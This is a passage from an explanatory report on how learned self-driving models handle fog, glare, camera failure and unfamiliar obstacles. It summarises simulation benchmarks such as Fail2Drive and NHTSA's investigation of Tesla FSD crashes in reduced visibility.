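The original and retrained networks both finished every run in ordinary weather. In low sun, which also features in real crash investigations, the original network collided in all three runs, twice after covering less than 15% of the route. It never finished with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and it finished one of three runs on a wet road. In total, it completed one of the 12 runs in these conditions, while the retrained network completed all 12. The retrained network also kept closer to the usual path in good weather, so robustness did not reduce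 its accuracy.

The original network finished its shorter route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but with real drops it failed all three times. The simulation therefore predicted the effect of real rain poorly, yet training on a random mixture of such simulations fixed the problem. Variety in the training images may have mattered more than realism, which is encouraging for developers with little footage of real storms.

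The evidence covers only one small network in one car on one street. The training and test data both came from that street, though in different seasons. Even if the 12 runs were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The speed was fixed, so the experiment could not show whether a controller would slow down in poor visibility, which matters most in dense fog.

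Too much training on simulated weather can also make a network less robust. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested four object detectors, the kind of network a modular car uses for perception. They increased the strength of simulated fog, rain, snow and lighting effects on 100 images until each detector's output changed. Averaged over all the effects, this happened at 72% of full strength for Faster R-CNN and at about 43% for the YOLO detectors, which run faster. Extra training on simulated weather raised these thresholds at first, but the gains shrank and robustness then declined as training continued. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained with only one recipe, so their result does not show when further training would start to make a driving network less robust.

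### Alpamayo R1 on altered recordings

Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, has 10 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as DAVE-2. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested it open-loop on 1,996 recorded clips, first unaltered and then with eight disturbances covering fog, darkness, excess brightness and random camera noise.

Fog and changes in brightness added little to the model's average error. Over a 6.4-second plan, its path lay on average 2.00 metres from the human driver's in the unaltered clips, 2.06 in light fog and 2.09 in heavy fog. Making the images much darker or brighter raised the error to 2.06 metres. The strongest noise raised it to 2.30, more than any weather effect did. A simple rule that continued straight at the same speed had an error of 6.32 metres.

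Priyadershi and Frtunikj set the heavy fog in this test at about 100 metres' visibility, enough for a car to stop from about 29 metres per second by the braking formula above. That is half as thick as the 50-metre fog in the worked example, so these results are little evidence of how the model would drive in fog that hides a stopped truck until it is too late to stop. The model also receives the car's recent motion, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj think kept its plans near the original path even when darkness changed its written reasoning.

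Individual plans moved more than the average error suggests. In heavy fog, 47% of plans shifted by more than 5 metres from the plan for the same unaltered clip, and under the strongest noise 71% did. The shift is measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres is not the size of a sideways swerve. If every point moved by the same amount, it would mean about 0.6 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say such shifts are enough to put a car several lanes out of its own at motorway speed, but the 5-metre threshold alone does not support that. Some of the shift may also be a change of speed along the same lane.

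The written explanations changed too, in 34% of heavy-fog clips and 53% of clips with the strongest noise. In one clip the model had planned to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but after the disturbance it wrote that nothing needed attention and planned to keep driving. The wording expressed no more doubt than before. Plans moved by about 2.7 metres per point when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it stayed the same. Even noise too mild to affect the average error changed 18% of explanations, slightly more than light fog did, so part of the change in heavier fog is probably the model's ordinary sensitivity to small differences in its input.

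The effect also depended on what the car was doing. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) sorted the same tests by driving situation in *When and How Severely*, fog did most harm in scenes with stop signals and in passing manoeuvres. Stop-signal scenes tolerated the strongest noise before the model's average error rose by 15%, and lane keeping tolerated a little less. Yet among plans whose explanation had changed, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two most severe groups of path changes, against 2.9% in lane keeping. A low average error can therefore hide a few badly wrong plans at stop signals, where a mistake may put the car in front of crossing traffic. The study did not simulate what would have happened next, so "severe" refers to the size of the path change, not to a crash.

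Six standard image-cleaning filters cut the combined shift by less than a metre out of more than 20, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Letting the model write out its reasoning lowered its average error, but by no more in heavy fog (0.25 metres) than in unaltered clips (0.30).

### Planned collisions in artificial weather

Another common test measures how often a planned path would hit a road user. nuScenes-C adds simulated damage, including weather, to nuScenes recordings, and researchers check the next three seconds of each plan against the recorded positions of other traffic. *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares its own planner with three others. The figures are open-loop collision rates at three seconds, in percent.

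| Planner | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| MomAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| GraphWorld | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Bad weather raised every planner's rate of bad plans, by a factor of about 1.4 for GraphWorld and more than 3 for SparseDrive in fog. The absolute numbers are tiny, since SparseDrive went from roughly 11 bad plans to 35 out of about 6,000 (150 validation scenes of about 40 frames each). A newer planner, *MomWorld* (2026), beat the best earlier results by 0.02 percentage points in each kind of weather, which is about one frame.

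Published figures for the same planner also differ. Song and colleagues report an average collision rate for SparseDrive in snow of 0.30% over the three seconds, while *DIVER* (2025) reports 0.17%. For DiffusionDrive, fog is the most dangerous of the three conditions in DIVER's figures and the least dangerous in GraphWorld's. The MomWorld paper reuses other planners' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them under identical settings. The nuScenes-C results support the claim that simulated weather makes planned paths worse, but they don't show whether fog or snow is worse or which planner is safest.

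Language-based planners may have a modest advantage. In *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025), planners built on vision-language models withstood simulated fog, snow, rain, darkness, brightness and motion blur better than UniAD and VAD in most cases, though Liao and colleagues still judged their robustness inadequate. Language models sometimes write something other than a usable path, and the usual error and collision measures leave those cases out. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the increase in error by one plus the share of unusable outputs, so that a planner can't improve its score by failing to produce a path. This test was also open-loop.

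A collision rate below 1% on recorded driving does not show that a planner drives safely in closed loop. Song and colleagues list three-second collision rates of 0.61% for UniAD and 0.42% for VAD on ordinary nuScenes recordings. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test that put the same planners in front of a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, where UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. Those scenes were deliberately dangerous, so closing the loop does not explain the whole difference. The test did not involve bad weather.

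Few researchers have run current planners in closed loop with damaged images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) did so with five models on ten simulated routes under severe image noise. Letting each model adjust itself during the drive improved the driving score of all five. However, the experiment used noise, not weather, and when there were several versions of the adjustment, the paper reported the one with the best score. In its tests on recordings, the adjustment made results worse in some scenes.

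### When the cameras fail

*Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examined two end-to-end planners, UniAD and the earlier ST-P3, under 24 conditions that included weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. When the cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that were not there.

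UniAD's empty object list gives the planner no reason to slow down. ST-P3's invented objects could cause needless braking or swerving, which endangers the traffic behind and alongside. A safety check that looks for sudden, implausible objects would catch ST-P3's failure but not UniAD's.

The thesis also trained a separate model to predict, from the planner's intermediate outputs, how much a condition would increase the risk of an accident. Predictors trained on severe conditions still worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. Footage of light haze and drizzle is much easier to collect than footage of whiteouts, so developers who train on whatever they have are likely to get a predictor that fails in severe weather.

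### Questions about real bad weather

Researchers usually simulate fog by applying a formula to a clear image. Yan and colleagues instead built ObsDriveBench from K-Radar, a collection of real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow with synchronised camera, lidar and radar. They wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 moments from those drives, covering how well a given sensor shows an object, where objects are, and what the car should do. The models only answered questions, so their scores do not measure driving, even open-loop.

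Most models chose the cautious action when visibility was poor. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model in *Lost in Fog*, did so in 99.6% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99.8%. Both were much worse at judging whether a proposed path was safe, where Alpamayo scored 42% and Gemini 72%. A model can score well on choosing an action by always picking the most careful option, without knowing where the danger is. A car that follows such a model might slow down in fog and still steer towards an obstacle.

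Yan and colleagues also found that models were poor at judging what each sensor could detect, especially radar, the sensor that bad weather degrades least. Alpamayo averaged 14% on the visibility questions. The format may partly explain this low score, because the models received the lidar and radar data as top-down images, which a camera-based driving model has had little need to interpret.

Weather did not always cause the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged visibility correctly more often in sleet (54%) than in normal weather (40%), and Gemini did about equally well in fog and in normal conditions, although Yan and colleagues describe a clear drop in performance from normal to bad weather.

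The effect of weather is clearer in a model trained for the study. Trained only on normal-weather scenes, it judged visibility correctly 65% of the time in normal weather but only 38% in sleet and 37% in snow. Reinforcement learning on real fog, rain, sleet and snow then brought its accuracy to between 63% and 68% in every condition.

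## What happened in real crashes when cameras could not see?

The best-documented crashes in poor visibility involve Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating them since October 2024. It counts nine, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

### The death on Interstate 17

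Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on a motorway near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, Johna Story, 71, who died at the scene. *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, in Lincoln Daily News, attributes this account to Arizona police. NHTSA gives the date of the crash as 28 November.

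The police did not charge the Tesla driver because the sun was in the driver's eyes, and they said glare had also contributed to the first collision. According to Carscoops, the car's own video also shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* calls Story's death the first known pedestrian fatality tied to FSD. The family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms.

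Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began work on an update to its degradation detection, the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

### The investigation so far

NHTSA relies heavily on a standing order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use. On 17 October 2024, after four such reports, it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of Tesla cars covered at about 2.4 million. Three weeks later, in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency also worried that drivers might not realise they had to judge whether conditions suited the system.

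On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles now covered at 3,203,754. Much of the increase probably comes from two more years of production, since the list now extends to 2026 models. The total includes every car equipped with FSD, even if its owner rarely uses it.

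The number of crashes had risen from four to nine. NHTSA learned of seven through reports under the standing order and two from Tesla directly. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from drivers or anyone else for the new stage, so the count depends heavily on what Tesla knows about its own cars. NHTSA was also examining six more recent crashes that might be related.

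On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the FSD version in each crash car, the distances at which the sensors detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and the reasons for several changes to the driver alerts. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA later moved the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

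By 5 December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. On 4 December it rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration, but that case did not concern visibility (Teslarati, *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*).

### How the warning failed

Tesla introduced degradation detection when it gave up radar. From mid-2021 it moved its cars to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision, and sent the new software to existing and new cars. The driving network outputs a path whatever the image shows, so a separate component has to recognise a bad view and warn the driver.

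In its July letter, NHTSA divides this process into stages and asks how long each one takes. The software must first detect the glare or dust after it comes into view, then decide whether to carry on or disengage, and alert the driver. If it disengages, the driver also needs time between the alert and the handover.

These delays matter because a car needs a long distance to stop. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the alert and press the brake, and then slows at 6 m/s². The car covers 150 metres before it stops, so the alert must come at least five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a stopped truck comes into view less than two seconds away. A useful warning therefore has to be triggered by the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible.

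NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency reports this last problem only for the additional crashes and does not say how many there were, so it may not apply to all nine crashes.

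Each failure makes the next one worse. If the software does not recognise the glare, nothing prompts the car to slow down or the driver to pay closer attention. If the cameras then miss the vehicle ahead, the network does not brake for it. When an alert comes, the driver has only a second or two to find the danger, often through the same glare, and react.

In 2024 Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety studies. It has also asked how many alerts in each crash were "non-driver facing", meaning that the car generated them but did not show them to the driver.

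A more sensitive detector of poor visibility is not necessarily safer. NHTSA's questions about two pieces of Tesla software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", refer to training data, classification thresholds and counts of false alarms. This suggests that Tesla trained a classifier to score how badly the view has deteriorated, with an alarm above a set score. If the threshold is low, the car warns or brakes for harmless haze and drivers learn to ignore it, but if it is high, the car misses real glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether any of them also increased missed cases.

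Such a classifier can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the risk predictors in the Waterloo thesis did in severe conditions. NHTSA has asked how many of Tesla's training images show fog, glare and dust.

In 2024 the agency described the suspected defect as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 it has described the defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. If the case ends in a recall, the remedy could therefore be a better alert sent over the air, with no change to the sensors or to how the car drives.

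### Tesla's update and the missing crashes

Tesla estimated that the update it began in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak claim for a repair, because a slightly earlier alert would count as affecting a crash even if the driver still had no time to stop. The estimate also implies that the update would have changed nothing in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

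Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have caused under-reporting for parts of the period. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. Both problems suggest that the count of nine is a minimum rather than a total, though neither shows that Tesla hid crashes.

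NHTSA has examined many more incidents than it has counted. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data that NHTSA requested on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight more. Both letters are in the file of the visibility investigation, but that alone does not establish how many of the 30 incidents happened in poor visibility.

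### Would radar have helped?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the cars less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* quotes messages in which he told the site's editor, Fred Lambert, that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Ordinary car radar is so imprecise that it can place a bridge or a metal sign in the car's lane. When the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software has to choose between them. If the cameras are nearly always right, the radar mostly adds false alarms.

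Musk conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Lambert pointed to products already on the market and says Musk did not respond. Lambert's article, which is openly critical of Tesla, later says Musk admitted that radar with vision is safer, but it leaves out Musk's condition that the radar be high-resolution.

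The signal-to-noise argument is strongest in clear weather. In direct glare or thick dust, the cameras supply little signal for radar to degrade, and a coarse radar echo from a stopped vehicle may be the only information the car has. Software could give radar more weight whenever the cameras are blinded, but it would first have to detect that they are, which Tesla's degradation detection often failed to do in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

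Tesla's second argument is that better image processing, which it calls "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla made this claim during an April 2025 earnings call, and NHTSA notes it in the summary that closed the first stage of the case. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings before ordinary image processing compresses them. That would keep more detail in very bright areas, but it could not restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum value or where light scattered inside the lens obscures the scene.

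Photon counting should help less in fog. A camera that needs half as much contrast gains about 12 metres of range in 50-metre fog, according to the contrast formula for fog. That is useful but far short of a motorway stopping distance. In July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla which cars had photon counting and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla has also said it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. No public test shows how much either change helps.

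In the Arizona crash, glare contributed to the first collision and blinded both the Tesla's driver and its cameras before the second. The crash shows a limit of the case for camera-only driving. Supporters argue that because people drive by sight, cameras and a good enough network should be able to do the same. But a car that drives as well as people do would still have trouble with low sun. It would also lose its fallback when it most needs one, because the sun is likely to dazzle the supervising driver and the cameras at the same time.

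Radar is unaffected by sun glare and works better than cameras in fog and dust, so it can still measure the distance to a vehicle that a camera cannot detect. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that removing radar could cause crashes when rain or sun blinded the cameras, but he overruled them.

The radar that Tesla removed might not have prevented the Arizona crash. The 4Runner was standing still, and conventional car radars often discount stationary objects at high speed because such objects are hard to tell from signs and bridges. In 2021, when most Teslas on the road still had radar, US regulators began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. A modern high-resolution radar separates objects much better, and a system designed to rely on it in glare would have had a better chance of avoiding the crash.

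The most suggestive item in NHTSA's file is an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla handed over during the first stage. In its July letter, NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. It has asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. Lambert concludes that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss. But its contents are not public, and the title would fit a test report, a proposal or one side of an internal debate equally well.

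The public record supports the critics' view that Tesla's cameras and warning software together were not enough in these conditions, and Tesla's own estimate for its update does not suggest that the update fixed the problem. But the record does not show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented.

### What nine crashes leave open

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often FSD drives safely in fog or glare. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles if it had covered 10 million miles in such conditions, and one every 11 million if it had covered 100 million. Neither rate would mean much without the rate for human drivers in the same weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not give the crash rate in fog or glare. Crash counts also miss failures in which the driver took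 over in time.

The crashes do not show whether end-to-end learning is at fault either. Tesla began releasing its single-network version widely in early 2024, so the car in the Arizona crash was probably running older software with more hand-written parts. The cars in the other crashes may have been running several different versions, so NHTSA's request for the FSD version in each car matters as much as its better-known request about radar.

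The effects of the sensors and the driving network are also hard to separate, because FSD relied only on cameras in every case and no comparison exists with otherwise identical cars that have radar. The warning software may have failed even where the network was driving as well as its images allowed, and the drivers may have been paying too little attention. NHTSA has pointed to Tesla's publicity as a possible reason for any inattention. It listed 15 public statements by the company and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In an earlier email, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, had questioned a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

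Much of the evidence that could distinguish between these causes is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could learn from them and that others could use them to smear the brand. One later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

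Reports on other crashes are similarly sparse. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from federal records. Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD was on during a fatal crash in Florida in September 2026, but withheld the account of what happened, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions (UA.News, *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*, 2026). Investigators have not linked that crash to poor visibility.

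The detection distances that NHTSA requested in July would be the most useful figures for telling a sensor problem from a software problem. If the cameras could still detect a stopped car 200 metres away in glare like that on Interstate 17, a better network or warning might have prevented the crash. If they could detect it only at 40 metres, no software using those cameras could have stopped a car from motorway speed in time, unless it had slowed the car before the obstacle came into view.

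## Do learned drivers avoid obstacles they have never seen?

In the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the cameras had a poor view of the road. A learned driver can also hit an object that its sensors detect clearly if its training never linked that kind of object with braking or steering. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can put a wall across a road without endangering anyone.

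### The Fail2Drive benchmark

Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, to measure how much worse a model drives in new situations. CARLA's standard tests reuse the objects and situations that developers train their models on, so a model can score well by memorizing them. Fail2Drive adds 17 new classes of situation that developers may not train on.

The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One shows a familiar scene, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing the pedestrian with a deer. The last column of this table gives the average drop in score from the familiar routes to the new ones for the four strongest learned models.

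| Group | What the new routes contain | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour (4 classes) | A road blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales; a wall across the road; people walking in the lane; a pedestrian crossing while the car passes roadworks | 53.6% |
| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles (3) | Cars parked at odd angles; roadworks with parts removed or swapped; obstacles built from unusual objects | 33.6% |
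| Braking for unfamiliar causes (5) | Animals; a pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object; a car braking without brake lights; an ordinary car, not an ambulance, taking the right of way; partly covered stop signs | 7.2% |
| Ignoring irrelevant objects (5) | Roadworks beside the road or in the opposite lane; a picture of a child or a red light; harmless objects near the car's path; a crowd on the pavement | 4.4% |

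Two measures go into the score. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate is the percentage of routes that a model completes cleanly. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. SimLingo, which Zhong and colleagues later retrained, had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0% on the new routes:

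$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\times 71.7\times 55.0}{71.7+55.0}\approx 62.2$$

Its harmonic mean on the familiar routes was 80.9, so it lost 18.7 points, or 23.1%. A model that never completes a route cleanly has a harmonic mean of zero, however far it drives.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | New routes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
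| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Full simulator data | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

The small drops in TCP's and Orion's scores do not make them robust, since both also drove poorly on the familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based expert, a hand-written program, to handle the new situations. Its high score shows that a car can solve them, but not how well hand-written rules cope with surprises.

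The falls for the four groups are not directly comparable either. When the new route has a blocked road, a wall or people walking in the lane, it is compared with the same road without the hazard. The 53.6% fall therefore includes the whole difficulty of the hazard, while the 7.2% fall mostly reflects a change in how a familiar hazard looks. For steering, the four models scored only about 56 to 68 even on the familiar obstacles, a range calculated from the published falls.

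### The painted wall and the missing sign

The correct response to the wall is to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes it. In four out of five routes, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest models' scores all fell from around 100 to zero, so none completed a single run cleanly, even where the wall was plain brick. In one recorded case, SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed, although a printed picture does not change what its lidar measures.

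TransFuser++ made the same kind of mistake with solid objects in the lane. The lidar data showed the obstacle clearly, but the network drew no box around it and drove on. It scored 22.8 on these unusual obstacles, the best of the four models, while the others scored between 11 and 12. Many of the objects came from the same collection as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphical style probably does not explain the failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned which objects call for a manoeuvre, but not the more general rule that a car must stay out of occupied space.

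Roadworks gave the clearest evidence of shortcut learning. When the testers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, although the rest of the site still blocked the lane. SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and fell from 100 to zero when the testers removed them but left the large sign in place. These drops probably rest on very few routes, because 100 pairs across 17 classes is about six pairs per class. They are good evidence that such shortcuts exist, but not of how often they matter.

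With people walking in the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs. Its written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there, which suggests that it was matching the scene to the closest description in its training data. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded correctly more often to animals that resembled people, such as deer and zebras with their long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

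A lower score did not always mean more dangerous driving. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs when the testers partly covered the signs, but it had recognised the signs and stopped, just too far back from the line. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often misjudged the angle of a badly parked car but still steered around it.

### A planner that knew where everything was

Perception errors alone do not explain these failures. PlanT 2.0 gets the true position and size of every object from the simulator, so its learned part only has to plan. It was the best learned model on the familiar routes, yet it lost a quarter of its score on the new ones and fell behind TransFuser++. Where vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score, the most of the four, and TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. PlanT 2.0 also made a full evasive manoeuvre for a mailbox on the centre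 line that was clear of the car's path, apparently because it had learned in training to swerve when it found a small object in that position.

Better sensors or better object detection would not have been enough, because the training drives contained no example of waiting at a blocked road.

Perception still matters, as the undetected objects in the lidar data show. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks a driving model's planned path against a separate set of detections and looks for another manoeuvre if the path is unsafe. With one driving model, this software completed 83.4% of Fail2Drive's routes, and 90.3% when it used the simulator's true data instead of those detections. Once a system can replace unsafe plans, perception errors make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

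### Newer models and the score itself

Scores have risen since the first tests, but the gap between familiar and new routes has hardly closed. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July 2026 BridgeDrive led the learned sensor-based models with 78.3 on the new routes, ahead of BevAD (74.9) and TFv6 (74.8). These three scored 16.1%, 12.2% and 18.4% lower on new routes than on familiar ones, compared with an average drop of 16.3% for the original seven models.

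Simple rules can help with some hazards that a network fails to handle. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added a check that reduces speed when radar finds any solid object on the planned path. It stopped TFv6 at the painted wall and raised its score on the new routes to 80.6. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines driving models with hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. With BridgeDrive, it reached a 96.5% success rate averaged over familiar and new routes, but its developers had by then revised the skills using Fail2Drive itself. The version they froze beforehand completed 80% to 82% of routes with two other models, which completed 64% to 67% on their own. This is the fairer estimate of how the method handles situations its developers have not seen.

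A driver that hits obstacles can also score higher than one that stops for them. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, narrowed the gap between two parked cars in steps until it closed. At the four narrowest widths, which left too little room to pass safely, SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and earned an average driving score of 52.2. TransFuser++, TFv6 and the rule-based expert stopped every time but scored only 37.8 to 40.6, because a car that stops covers less of the route. BridgeDrive, the leader on Fail2Drive, never stopped either, and in one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres. Fail2Drive's harmonic mean partly guards against such misleading scores, since a run with a collision does not count as a success.

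Bulat and colleagues propose scoring the decision instead, with equal weight for passing cleanly when there is room and stopping when there is not. A car that always stops scores 0.50. Across the blocked gap test and two tests of turning across oncoming traffic, the expert scored 0.74, TFv6 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. The ranges for the leading models overlap, so their order is uncertain, but SimLingo and BridgeDrive both did worse than a car that always stops.

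In some of the same experiments, unfamiliar objects caused few problems when the car had plenty of room. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, including a trampoline, a dog house and a playground slide, half a metre into the car's route, leaving about 8 metres free. Every model tested passed 12 of the objects cleanly in all its runs. But when a vending machine left a gap of as little as 2.3 metres, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo. TFv6 and BridgeDrive had learned from that expert's driving, so they may have copied its mistake.

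### Aggressive traffic

An ordinary car can be an unfamiliar obstacle if it behaves in a way that is rare in the training data. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested UniAD and VAD against vehicles that cut in, braked suddenly or forced their way through junctions. The tests used 500 segments of recorded real traffic and an image generator that turned each situation into realistic camera views.

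Each test runs twice. In the first run the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, and the platform notes the path that the tested model takes. A prediction network then proposes 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=p\cdot c^{\,w_c}\cdot e^{-w_jJ},\qquad c=\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

Here *p* is the probability that a real driver would take the path, *t* is the time step when the chosen vehicle would first hit the tested car, and *J* measures how jerky the path is. Because γ lies between 0 and 1, an earlier collision gives a higher *c*. The weights *w* set how much collisions and smoothness count. In the second run, the chosen vehicle follows this path while the tested model drives again.

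UniAD completed 86.7% of segments in ordinary traffic and 39.8% with an aggressive vehicle present. VAD completed 80.6% and 40.8%. The completion rate doesn't account for whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision, so some failures may have been unavoidable. The models also replanned only twice a second, a fifth of the usual rate.

UniAD's object-detection score was 38 on real images and 18 on the generated ones. Poor images cannot explain the whole drop in its driving performance, because it drove well on the same kind of images in ordinary traffic. But they could have delayed its recognition of a car that cut in, so Geng and colleagues are too confident in ruling out image quality.

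### Photorealistic crash tests

NeuroNCAP produces more realistic images by starting from real footage. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, trained a neural renderer on recorded nuScenes drives, so that it could show the same street from new positions with vehicles moved or added. They then set up collisions modelled on European crash-avoidance tests. A vehicle stands in the lane, drifts into it from the opposite direction, or crosses from the side, and the car will hit it in about four seconds if it does nothing. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. A run without a collision earns five stars, and a run with one earns

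$$4\times\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where *v*ᵢ is the impact speed and *v*ᵣ the speed at which the car would have hit had it done nothing. Halving the impact speed earns two stars.

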